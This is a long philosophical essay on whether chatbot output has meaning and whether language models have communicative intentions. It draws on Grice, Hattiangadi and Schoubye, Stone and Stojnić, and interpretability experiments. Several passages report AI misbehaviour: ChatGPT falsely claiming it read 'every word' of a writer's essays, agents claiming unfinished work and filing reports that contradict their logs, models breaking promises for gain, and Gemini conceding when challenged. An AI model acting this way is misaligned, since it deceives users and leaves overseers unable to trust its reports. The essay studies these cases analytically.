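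Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A network that learns which captions go with which pictures has learned how two sets of vectors are related, which doesn't by itself make either set refer to anything in the world. So a model such as Gemma 4 doesn't achieve referential grounding just by taking in images and audio. Training that rewarded the model for correctly describing what was in front of a camera would, on their account, ground its words.

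The same reasoning applies to tools. Giving a finished model access to a thermometer gives it new information but doesn't change why training preserved its internal states. If developers instead let the model consult weather instruments during training and rewarded it when its forecast matched the next day's reading, its reward would depend on the actual temperature rather than on anyone's opinion of the forecast. Automatic checks of mathematical answers, like those used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, don't depend on human opinion either. They might help to ground a model's states in numbers, but they would do little to ground its states about rivers or people.

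## Whether words need a speaker's intention to have meaning

Much of the disagreement over "Peano" was about whether a speaker has to intend anything for a name to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any word, not just a name, has literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions. They also argue that language models can't have those intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless. Whether models can have the intentions depends on how they work, but the claim that words need them is about language in general, and its plausibility depends on how much an intention has to involve.

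### Grice's three clauses

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings them by mistake on a half-empty bus. Grice wanted to explain the second use, which he thought had to involve what people mean by the rings.

On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance (which can be a gesture or a drawing) if she intends three things:

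1. that the utterance produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief;
2. that the audience recognise this intention;
3. that this recognition help to produce the effect.

Suppose a woman shows a man a drawing she has made of his wife being too familiar with a neighbour. The drawing meets all three clauses because she wants him to believe that this happened, wants him to realise that she is telling him so, and expects that realisation to be part of his reason for believing it. If he took the drawing for a doodle, he would conclude nothing from it.

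A photograph of the same scene would not meet the third condition, since the husband would become suspicious even if he came across it by accident. Leaving someone's handkerchief near a murder scene to mislead a detective doesn't meet the second, because the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention. A spontaneous frown doesn't meet the first, because it may reveal displeasure but the person frowning isn't trying to produce any effect.

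Even people who plainly mean what they say don't always meet Grice's conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives the example of a student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815. The student isn't trying to make the examiner believe this, because the examiner already does. Grice later suggested that the student wants the examiner to believe that the student believes it. That revision doesn't cover a station employee who reads out the departures because it is her job and doesn't care whether anyone believes her. So failing to meet Grice's conditions would not by itself show that a chatbot means nothing.

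### Goals and implicit intentions

Having a goal requires much less than having an intention. A heat-seeking missile and a robot vacuum cleaner both adjust their behaviour until they reach a goal, and Green and Michel (2022) point out in *What Might Machines Mean?* that we can explain this without supposing that either has mental representations.

Grice argues that someone can deliberately try to influence another person without meaning anything by it. He imagines getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor leaves to get the money whether or not he realises that his host wants him gone, so the host hasn't told him anything. If the host had pointed to the door, he could have meant that the visitor should leave. Similarly, even if training gave a chatbot the goal of keeping users interested, the chatbot wouldn't necessarily mean anything by its replies.

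Most people don't consciously form anything like Grice's three-part intention when they talk, and Grice accepted this. He thought we normally assume that a speaker intends what people usually convey with the same words, and use the context to resolve doubts. For example, if a man calls for a pump at a fire, we can tell from the context that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

Young children are a harder case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infants communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but usually don't show that they understand false beliefs until between three and a half and four. Some researchers think children are sensitive to other people's mental states much earlier. Still, if a theory implied that a two-year-old's words had no meaning, that would be a serious objection to it.

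Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this objection by requiring only implicit intentions. Sita, an English speaker, uses the word "bat" to express two concepts, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a thought involving the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to communicate that thought. She also needs some beliefs about what her words mean and how others will take them, but these can be implicit too. She doesn't have to be able to describe these intentions or beliefs, so a child could meet the requirement.

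This makes their first premise more plausible, but it also means they can't simply rely on Grice for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that a sentence means what its users standardly mean by it. On this view, sentence meaning depends on the intentions of people who use the language, but not obviously on an intention behind each use. A sentence produced by a machine could then have the meaning people standardly give it.

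One objection to Grice's view is that nobody has ever used most of the possible sentences of a language, so there is nothing that people standardly mean by them. His defenders can reply that people's intentions fix the meanings of the sentences they do use, and therefore of the words in those sentences. New sentences then get their meanings from the words they combine. Nobody has worked out this reply in detail. If it succeeds, it explains how new sentences have meaning, whether a person or a chatbot produces them.

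### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need their own argument that each use of words requires an intention. They begin with ambiguous sentences. Besides the case in which Sita mistakes sports equipment for an animal, they imagine her overhearing someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeating it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. The first speaker's intention then determines what Sita has reported. But if she sees something in the window herself and can't tell which kind of bat it is, it would be odd for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window". They conclude that a speaker who isn't deferring to someone else must have one meaning in mind.

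Pronouns raise the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. Readers who know that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far will assume that Sita was wearing them. With the right background, the sentence could also mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses or that Sita was wearing Maya's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. They conclude that if a language model produced the sentence without such an intention, there would be no fact about what it had said, and the output would be meaningless.

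This conclusion doesn't follow, because words can have meaning without having a single settled meaning. On all four readings, Sita saw Maya, and one of the two was wearing red glasses that belonged to her or to the other. If neither woman had ever owned red glasses, the second sentence would be false on every reading.

Green makes a similar point about names. If a model's training text often uses "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name may be ambiguous in the model's output. As with "kiwi", the surrounding words will often show which one it refers to. Sometimes nothing will settle the reference, but competent speakers are also sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

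Hattiangadi and Schoubye know that these cases alone don't show that all output is meaningless, so they offer a more general argument:

1. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could give them one.
2. Conventions give expressions their standing meanings, but the conventions are arbitrary and vary between communities.
3. People can communicate only if they reliably settle on the same interpretation.
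4. So the speaker's intention has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion.

In their example, Sita says "There is something in the boot". In Canada a boot is footwear, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. They think Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. However, if she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she can't mean the storage space, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise that intention.

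The first three steps show that something must connect a string of marks to one set of conventions, but not that it must be an intention. The Toronto example suggests that the audience and the setting already help make this connection. Suppose someone in Leeds asks a chatbot whether a pushchair will fit in her hatchback, and it answers that the pushchair will go in the boot. The conversation seems enough to settle which sense of "boot" applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this explains only how the user interprets the answer.

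A more serious difficulty is that their argument also applies to thoughts. They object that vectors can't determine what a model's words mean because any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. But a pattern of activity in Sita's brain does too, so something has to make one of her concepts a concept of flying mammals. If that is the concept's causal history or its role in her thinking, they have to explain why the history of the word "bat", or its role in the language, couldn't give the word its meaning without her intention.

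### Why meaningless output would still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. They think readers give the output "ersatz meaning" by treating it as though a competent speaker had written it. People can read the ants' sentence about Peano the same way.

In their example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They hold that there is no fact about which sense "bat" has in the reply. The user still has good reason to read it as the animal, because that makes the reply relevant and more likely to teach her something. If she read it as the sports equipment, the reply would be obviously false. On their view, her aim is to get the most benefit from pretending that the model meant something, not to discover what it meant.

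This reasonably explains how a user chooses an interpretation, but pretending alone can't explain why the reply is true. A user who doesn't know that bats can fly can't supply that fact herself, and she would get it from an ant trail only by luck. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can add that the model produces strings that are usually true when people read them as English, just as a thermometer can be accurate without meaning anything by its reading. But then the ersatz meaning of nearly every sentence is the same as its ordinary English meaning. The remaining disagreement is whether a chatbot's answer is literally true or false, or only so within a pretence.

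### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think critics of chatbots need to accept that chatbot output literally has meaning. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised an essay it had not retrieved and credited her with lines she hadn't written. When she asked whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading "every word". To call this reply false, we have to treat it as meaning something.

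They set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. They think a sentence can be meaningful, and therefore true or false, even if the chatbot that produced it means nothing by it.

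Stone and Stojnić argue that the second claim is wrong even about people. In their main example, a doctor wants a nurse to give medication to Mary, the patient in Room 9, at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, she can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. On their view, the doctor meant Mary at six, but his sentence meant Jane at seven. If a sentence's meaning had to match the speaker's intention too closely, his sentence would have had no meaning.

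In a second example, the doctor writes the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse was under an illusion of meaning.

Neither example is a fair test of whether words can have meaning without any intention, because the doctor has intentions in both. In the first, he intends to speak English and to refer to the patient in the room he is pointing at. He is wrong about who that patient is, but his intention to refer to whoever is in the room is enough to explain why his words are about Jane.

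The message is even weaker evidence. "Test" can mean a school exam or a medical procedure, and the doctor had the exam in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say the message was about the exam and the nurse took "test" in the wrong sense, as Sita's listeners did with "bat". The nurse's mistake was reasonable, but that doesn't show what the message literally meant.

Slips of the tongue are better evidence that a word can have meaning without the speaker intending to use it. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. She has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz, even though she never intended to say "rats". Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that a thought activates several related words and the most active one comes out, even if it is wrong. Stone and Stojnić conclude that this process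 determines which word someone has used. The word then has its usual meaning because of its history and the conventions of the language.

If autocorrect changes "I'll bring the wine" to "I'll bring the twine", nobody has chosen the last word, but it still means twine. Still, both the sender and the person who said "rats" intended to use English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention determines which conventions apply, and that those conventions give the wrong word its meaning.

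Talking in one's sleep comes closer to speaking without any intention. Green and Michel point out that someone who says "I promise to visit you" in her sleep hasn't promised anything, but they don't infer that her sentence has no content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that her concepts played a part in producing the words. They can say the same about almost any human example, so such examples can't easily settle whether words would have meaning without any intention.

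Stone and Stojnić also compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that people have already decided that the game is chess, whereas "boot" belongs to more than one variety of English. But people have often decided which language to use with a chatbot too. Its developers trained it to reply in the user's language, and the user has just written in English. The first premise therefore seems too strong. Something has to connect a sentence to a language, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that it must be an intention in whatever produced the sentence.

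### Whether grammar can settle pronouns

The red glasses example is still a problem for Stone and Stojnić, because the conventions of English don't obviously determine who "she" is. They think these conventions include rules about how sentences fit together, and that these rules make one person or thing more prominent than the others. On their view, a pronoun refers to the most prominent candidate that fits it.

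Stone and Stojnić's evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to hear this as a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", although the sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. The two halves are parallel, so readers match "her" with Reagan, who occupies the same position in the first half. According to Stone and Stojnić, this reading persists even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. They infer that a rule of the language has overridden the speaker's intention.

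That is good evidence that a speaker's intentions don't always determine the reading, but the rules sometimes allow more than one. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz pokes Phil if she is reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence is comparing what two people did to him. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two different structures, each of which determines who "him" is. But something still has to determine which structure the sentence has. In a longer text, the surrounding sentences may do this. If a chatbot produced the sentence with no surrounding text, perhaps nothing would, and the sentence would stay ambiguous, as Green suggests for "Aristotle".

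### Speaking for the people who built the system

Someone who thinks meaning requires an intention can look for that intention outside the machine. When a spokesperson announces that a city council has approved a new bus station, the council approves the spending through her, even if she voted against it. Green and Michel call this a proxy speech act. They credit a 2013 paper by Nickel with the idea that systems that generate language can speak this way for the engineers who designed them.

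Green and Michel begin with an official who writes to tell a taxpayer that she still owes $198. They doubt that he needs the layered intentions Grice described. In their view, it is enough that the state has authorised him to write and that he stays within its commitments. His letter expresses one of these commitments, which can exist before anyone has calculated them. A state that taxes income at 6%, for example, is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000.

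Green and Michel then imagine an automatic system whose cameras record a driver going 100 km/h where the limit is 80, and which sends the driver a letter demanding €50. The letter conveys information because the authorities designed the system to do this. But Green and Michel doubt that the system itself asserts anything, since it has goals but no mental representations of what it is trying to achieve. They think a more advanced police robot that kept track of traffic, questioned drivers and decided whether to fine them could make assertions and give warnings on behalf of the police.

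The proxy view works well for the speeding letter, whether or not the system itself asserts anything, because the authorities decided what counts as speeding and what the letter should say about it. Programs that write weather reports are similar. They take figures from a simulation, and engineers design each stage so that the text reports those figures accurately. The designers' intentions can explain what a sentence means even if nobody foresaw that exact sentence.

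Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot generally has no such figures to report, and that its designers don't decide what it should say or how. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Guinzburg, no designer had decided that the phrase would refer to her essays.

It is also hard to say what a chatbot's developer is committed to. A chatbot may argue for a new tax in one conversation and against it in another, but the company that built it isn't committed to both positions. It also isn't plausible that OpenAI told Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays. If ChatGPT went beyond anything OpenAI had authorised, it wasn't speaking as OpenAI's proxy. Yet Guinzburg understood the sentence and had good reason to call it false.

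The proxy view fits some chatbots better than others. If an insurer's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers flooding, the insurer already has a commitment about flood coverage and has set up the chatbot to answer on its behalf. Nickel thinks the people and companies behind such a system are ultimately responsible for what it says. If the answer is wrong, the customer and the insurer may disagree about whether the insurer has to pay. Their disagreement is about who is responsible for the sentence, since both already know what it means.

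## Whether the design of these models rules out intentions

Even if words can have meaning without an intention behind them, a chatbot might still intend something by what it writes. The second premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is that chatbots have no such intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject their conclusion about meaning but also see strong reasons to think that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Both pairs argue from how engineers build and train the models.

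Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a fairly low standard for having an intention, since it can be implicit as long as the speaker's thought explains what she says. By this standard, a network would be close to having intentions if it had internal states that represented what a reply was about and produced that reply. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether a trained network has such states, so most of the design arguments need experimental evidence too.

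### Tokens, vectors and proteins

Many tokens aren't units of meaning, as the argument from tokenisation assumes, but it doesn't follow that the model loses the information about which units are meaningful. Joining byte-pair tokens back together restores the original text, so tokenisation preserves any information the text contained about its meaningful parts. Ordinary spelling doesn't mark the boundaries between the meaningful parts of "unhelpful" either, and readers learn to find them by comparing it with other words. A network can likewise combine several tokens into one word in its later layers.

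The argument about "bat" has a false premise, since a transformer gives the word different vectors in different contexts. It is also wrong about what produces the word. When a chatbot writes "Yes, a bat is a mammal", the vector for "bat" can't produce the word, because "bat" isn't in the text yet. The model computes the probability of "bat" from the vector at the position of "a", which already contains information from the user's question about flying mammals. A question about cricket would produce a different vector at that position, but both vectors could lead to the token "bat", just as Sita's two concepts lead to the same sound.

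*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how much such differences can matter. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues studied BART and T5, two encoder-decoder models, on text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. From the models' vectors for a mention of a beaker, simple probes could predict whether the beaker was empty or full at that point, even when the text only implied it. The probes were up to 97% accurate across the datasets. When the researchers edited the vectors to represent a beaker as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

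So the vectors for one word can differ with the situation and control what the model writes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. But the experiment was about the states of objects, not the senses of an ambiguous word, and an encoder can use later words that a decoder-only model can't. Andreas also notes that models often lose track of things, particularly when a text contains negation.

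The editing experiment rules out some interpretations of the vector. If the edited part had represented the beaker's colour, changing it should not have stopped the pouring. Other interpretations remain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could appeal to their claim that any set of vectors has many. But activity in Sita's brain also has many possible interpretations.

Their claim that a transformer can't tell text from amino acids holds only before training. It also seems to require more than their own account of implicit beliefs does. They allow that a child can use words competently without having the concept of a convention or of meaning. If Sita's beliefs about words consist in having concepts that correspond to them, it is unclear why a model would also need to represent that its data is language.

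### Training and sampling

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, training gives a model at most an intention to predict tokens. Their argument assumes that a model only ever learns to predict, which is false of models trained with reinforcement learning. The inference is also doubtful for a base model. In pretraining, there is a real next token to predict. When someone uses the model to write something new, there isn't one, so there is nothing for the model to intend to predict.

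Post-training may give a model more suitable goals. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, suggests that fine-tuning arguably gives models implicit goals, such as following instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies, and that a prompt might add others. A critic could say that these are still only tendencies to produce certain strings. Varying the strings would be one way to check. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to keep a surprise party secret, and it does so however another guest phrases the question, in English or in French. A goal concerning the party would explain this behaviour, whereas a tendency to avoid particular words would not.

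Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast a language model with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She recalls that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and this belief and her wish to answer lead her to say so. They claim that a model has no memories about Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which tokens occur together. There is evidence against this empirical claim. The probes that recovered the locations of places from Llama 2 found information organised by geography. Andreas also cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found that GPT models contain localised representations of background knowledge about things.

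Their argument from random sampling compares the single tokens a model draws with the whole sentences Sita chooses among to express one belief. But a model's whole answers can also express the same thing when their first tokens differ. Asked for the capital of Australia, a chatbot might begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It", and go on to write "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "It's Canberra".

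A fairer test would be to ask the model the question a hundred times and compare its answers. If it names Canberra 98 times in various wordings, the variation is much like Sita's. If it is asked where an obscure chemist was born and names thirty different towns, there is probably no single belief behind its answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then be right about the chemist but not about Canberra.

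Critics also object that each token depends on the ones before it. This is true of people too, since someone who has begun a sentence with "Neither" has limited what can follow. The dependence counts against intention when a random draw settles the content. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4, and then writes a justification for whichever word the program draws, the draw explains the answer better than any belief does. Experiments on planning test how often the content is settled before the first word.

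### What a reward model scores

Stone and Stojnić start from post-training, so their argument doesn't depend on the claim that models only learn to predict. They focus on the reward model, a second network that learns from people's rankings to assign scores to texts. Nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that express a particular proposition, and it might just give higher scores to texts with certain words. Suppose a user writes, "Which is further north, Leeds or York? I think it's Leeds." A chatbot whose training favoured replies beginning with "Yes" might answer, "Yes, it's York." Stone and Stojnić conclude that chatbots may well lack the desire to express any proposition.

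Their description of the reward model is accurate, but the reward model is normally used during training, not when the language model answers a user's question. The trained model could therefore be sensitive to something other than what the scores measured. Similarly, a driving instructor may mark a learner only on visible things, such as checking the mirrors, but the learner may still come to drive with the aim of not hitting cyclists.

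Scoring texts can also mean scoring their content. A program that checks answers to a mathematics problem can accept both "0.5" and "1/2" and reject "0.6", so the reward depends on the number, not on how the model writes it. Tests of computer code similarly check what the code does. The objection is therefore weaker for models trained on checked results, at least for the part that is checked. If a program checks only the final number, the model could give any explanation with it and receive the same reward.

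### Commitment

Stone and Stojnić's second reason comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguished intentions from mere objectives. Someone who intends to catch the 9.15 to Leeds works out when to leave the house, turns down a meeting at nine, and doesn't reconsider each time she hears of a slightly cheaper ticket. People benefit from treating some questions as closed because they have limited time to think. An ideal optimiser would choose whatever scored best at each moment. Stone and Stojnić think it unclear whether reinforcement learning involves commitment to any specific outcome.

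However, most of the optimising happens in training. The finished model runs on fixed weights, and it may have learned a tendency to stick to a plan. Training that rewards an agent for completing long tasks should favour this tendency, because an agent that kept changing its plan would seldom finish. Whether current agents have the tendency has to be judged from their behaviour.

One early example suggested that chatbots committed to very little. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) consider a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. The chatbot gives answers that fit its previous ones without ever choosing an object, and if the player gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, whereas a person who had thought of a piano at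 the start would say "piano" both times.

Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that this is easy to fix by having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. Stone and Stojnić think such reasoning makes little difference, because it only adds constraints and the same reward model still captures the system's preferences. But a constraint on later choices is a large part of what Bratman meant by commitment. Recording an object isn't enough by itself, because the model must also keep to it when a later question would make another object more convenient.

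AI agents often fail to do what they agreed to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which examines promises that AI agents can't fulfil, cites recent studies in which agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, claimed to have completed work they hadn't, and wrote reports that didn't match the logs of their actions. These failures suggest that agents' commitments are unreliable, but they don't show that the agents never had any, since people also abandon their plans and exaggerate what they have done.

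*Empty Commitments* mentions two new benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, that test whether an agent later acts on an intention. A test closer to Bratman's idea of intention would let the agent start on a plan and then offer it a slightly better one. An agent that switched every time would look like a pure optimiser, while one that switched only for a large improvement would be treating the choice of plan as mostly settled. Meaning something by a single sentence probably takes much less commitment, because the intention only has to last until the end of the sentence.

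Speakers also commit themselves to what they assert. Piwek, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, describes conversation as a game in which people who assert something must avoid contradicting it and be ready to defend it. In 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, while ChatGPT offered to recompute each time. He concluded that neither behaved like a speaker who cares how others judge what she says. Gemini's concessions are good evidence that it wasn't committed to its answers. Recomputing, however, seems a reasonable response to a challenge, and a person who did care would probably do the same.

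### The listener

On Grice's analysis, a speaker who means something intends to affect a particular audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Stone and Stojnić object that a reward model tracks the overall preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the person using the chatbot.

The training signal does come from a crowd of raters, but they can reward a model for adapting its answers to individual users. If raters prefer a simple explanation for a user who says she is nine and a technical one for a user who says she is an engineer, training will favour answers that suit the user. People also learn how to talk to new listeners from their experience with previous ones.

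Stone and Stojnić make a better point about raters, who may prefer an answer because it flatters them, whether or not they understand or believe it. It is even less clear how a score could reward a model for getting someone to believe something by having them recognise the model's intention. Training on checked results doesn't help, because the program that checks a calculation has no beliefs to change. Such training may bring a model closer to meeting Bratman's conditions without bringing it closer to meeting Grice's. If developers rewarded an agent when a colleague acted correctly on its message, the reward would at least depend on the message's effect on a particular person.

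Tiehen argues that language models can't meet Grice's requirement. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he claims that they can't learn or understand causal relations. He thinks speech acts require an understanding of other minds, which in turn requires a causal theory of how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour. He concludes that language models can't perform speech acts.

The first step is the most doubtful. Correlations alone often don't show what causes what, but text also contains explanations of causes and reports of experiments. If a model is trained by rewarding it for fixing programs, it can also change a line of code, run the program and see how the result differs. It then has evidence from its own interventions, which passive observation doesn't supply.

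### Goals of one's own

Another argument applies to artifacts of any kind, however engineers train them. It relies on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watchmaker decides what a watch is for and how its parts will move. An organism, even a single cell, maintains itself by organising the matter it consists of. The argument runs as follows:

1. Speaking is a kind of action, and actions require intentions.
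2. An intention has to serve a goal that is the agent's own.
3. Organisms have goals of their own, but the goals of a mechanism come from the people who make or use it.
4. Language models are mechanisms, so they have no intentions and don't speak.

The argument's test for intentions is whether an error could be deliberate. A police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. If a chatbot gives hopeless advice about hunting deer, we can ask whether it malfunctioned or did so on purpose to protect the deer. The Kantian thinks the second possibility makes no sense for a chatbot, and concludes that the chatbot has no intentions.

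Attributing intentions to these models may make sense. *Empty Commitments* cites a 2026 study in which models broke public promises for gain in strategic settings. If a model breaks its promises when it gains by doing so and keeps them otherwise, malfunction explains the pattern poorly. A Kantian can reply that whoever set up the game supplied the goal of winning, and that an intention requires a goal of the model's own.

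The third step is therefore the important one. A soldier on watch who reports that a truck is crossing the bridge may be there only because of her orders, but she still means what she says. Perhaps this is because she has goals of her own, such as staying alive. But a bacterium also maintains itself without meaning anything, so self-maintenance isn't enough for meaning. The main evidence that it is necessary is that everything known to have intentions has been alive.

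The Kantian argument itself weakens this evidence, because it includes the concession that language models organise themselves to some extent. For example, one part of the original transformer learned to help work out what pronouns refer to, though no engineer had given it that job. Kant thought only living things could find their own way of solving a problem. If models can do this without being alive, they might also come to have goals without being alive.

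Some defenders of the models argue that people who deny that models have communicative intentions assume a Gricean picture of linguistic competence that psychology has shown to be false of humans. If people often talk without forming elaborate intentions about their listeners' minds, lacking such intentions doesn't distinguish a model from us. Piwek lends this some support by quoting the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think most of the reasons people give for their actions are rationalisations after the fact.

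This is a good reply to the demand that a reward model track the recognition of intentions, since perhaps few human conversations would meet a similar demand. It is less effective against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require only implicit intentions. It also removes a reason to deny that models have intentions without giving a reason to think they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they do. It points out that even if Grindrod is right that a model's words are about things, his theory leaves open whether the model uses those words intentionally.

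### Whose intention it would be

There is better evidence that models represent other people's intentions. Andreas argues that, when predicting text, a model sometimes infers a rough, partial picture of what the writer believes and wants, and that this picture affects what the model writes the way an author's own intentions would.

His simplest demonstration is an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both. Each article has a single author. Suppose each set has ten statements, with no overlap, and authors pick statements at random. If an article opens with a statement from the first set, the odds are two to one that its author is type A rather than type O, because a type O author has twice as many statements to choose from. After five such statements, the odds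 are 32 to 1. A model that predicts the next statement well therefore has to infer which type of author is probably writing.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labels showing who had written them. Among the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% were consistent with type B, and 36% fitted only type O. A probe on the network's internal state partway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time.

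In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found something similar in real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

Prompts can have a similar effect. Stephanie Lin and colleagues gave models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. The models gave true answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The weights were the same throughout, so a single truthfulness score for a model would not have shown how much its truthfulness depended on the prompt.

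Andreas thinks his encyclopedia model clearly isn't, as a whole, an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. It can represent an author's intention without having that intention, as a novelist can represent a murderer's. But the novelist has her own intentions about the book, and a base model may have none. The unit that tracks favourable reviews does what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say an implicit intention does, since it represents an attitude and explains the words that express it. If they don't want to count it as an intention, they need to add a condition, presumably that the state belong to someone.

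Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the intention belongs to a character. On their view, a chatbot plays a part set up by its prompt and the conversation, much as an improvising actor does. The character may have beliefs and aims, but the underlying system has none of its own. They describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which says that France are the champions. It is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, and it isn't making an honest mistake, because it has no beliefs.

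Playing a part doesn't always prevent someone from meaning what they say. An actor who tells another actor to take two aspirin hasn't given anyone medical advice, but a receptionist can fake a cheerful manner and still tell a visitor that the lift is broken. A chatbot is like the receptionist in that it addresses a real person about real things, but if Shanahan and colleagues are right, it is also like the actor, because there is nobody behind the part who could mean anything. They also admit that the distinction between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once a system can send e-mails.

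Their account is mainly about base models before reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to current chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story the model is generating, and the speaker has a more stable personality than an improvised part would have. They leave open whether post-training also gives the model goals of its own beyond generating plausible text, and whether longer post-training will make models less like characters. If either is true, the character may no longer be the only candidate for the speaker.

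Shanahan doesn't think that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that his earlier warnings were about when to use words such as "belief". A person who wants to know whether a pot is full can look, and may then change what she says, but a simple chatbot can't check. He thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as systems gain vision, tools and bodies, and the same seems true of intention. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its earlier statement is doing some of what the person does when she checks the pot.

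David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the speaker more narrowly. He argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a model that defends a tax in one conversation and attacks it in another hasn't contradicted itself, because each conversation had a different speaker.

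If the player in a game of twenty questions regenerates the chatbot's last reply and gets "harp" instead of "piano", the conversation splits into two versions with different answers. Nothing in their shared history determined which object the chatbot had in mind. If the chatbot had written "piano" in a hidden note at the start, both versions would have contained the note, and "harp" would have been a false answer.

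## Whether a model settles what to say before it writes

Some people argue that chatbots don't intend anything because chatbots write one token at a time, and so can't have anything in mind beyond the next token. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* states the premise that there is no hidden "mind state", only a function from the tokens so far to probabilities for the next one, and that any concepts or strategies that appear during the computation "are cleared at each step".

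A transformer can reuse its earlier work because attention gives each new position access to the vectors at earlier ones, and the causal mask stops later tokens from changing those vectors. If the network computes at the end of one line that the next could end with "rabbit", that result remains available throughout the next line without being recomputed at every word. This design makes planning possible, but only experiments can show whether a trained model plans.

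### LeCun's compounding errors

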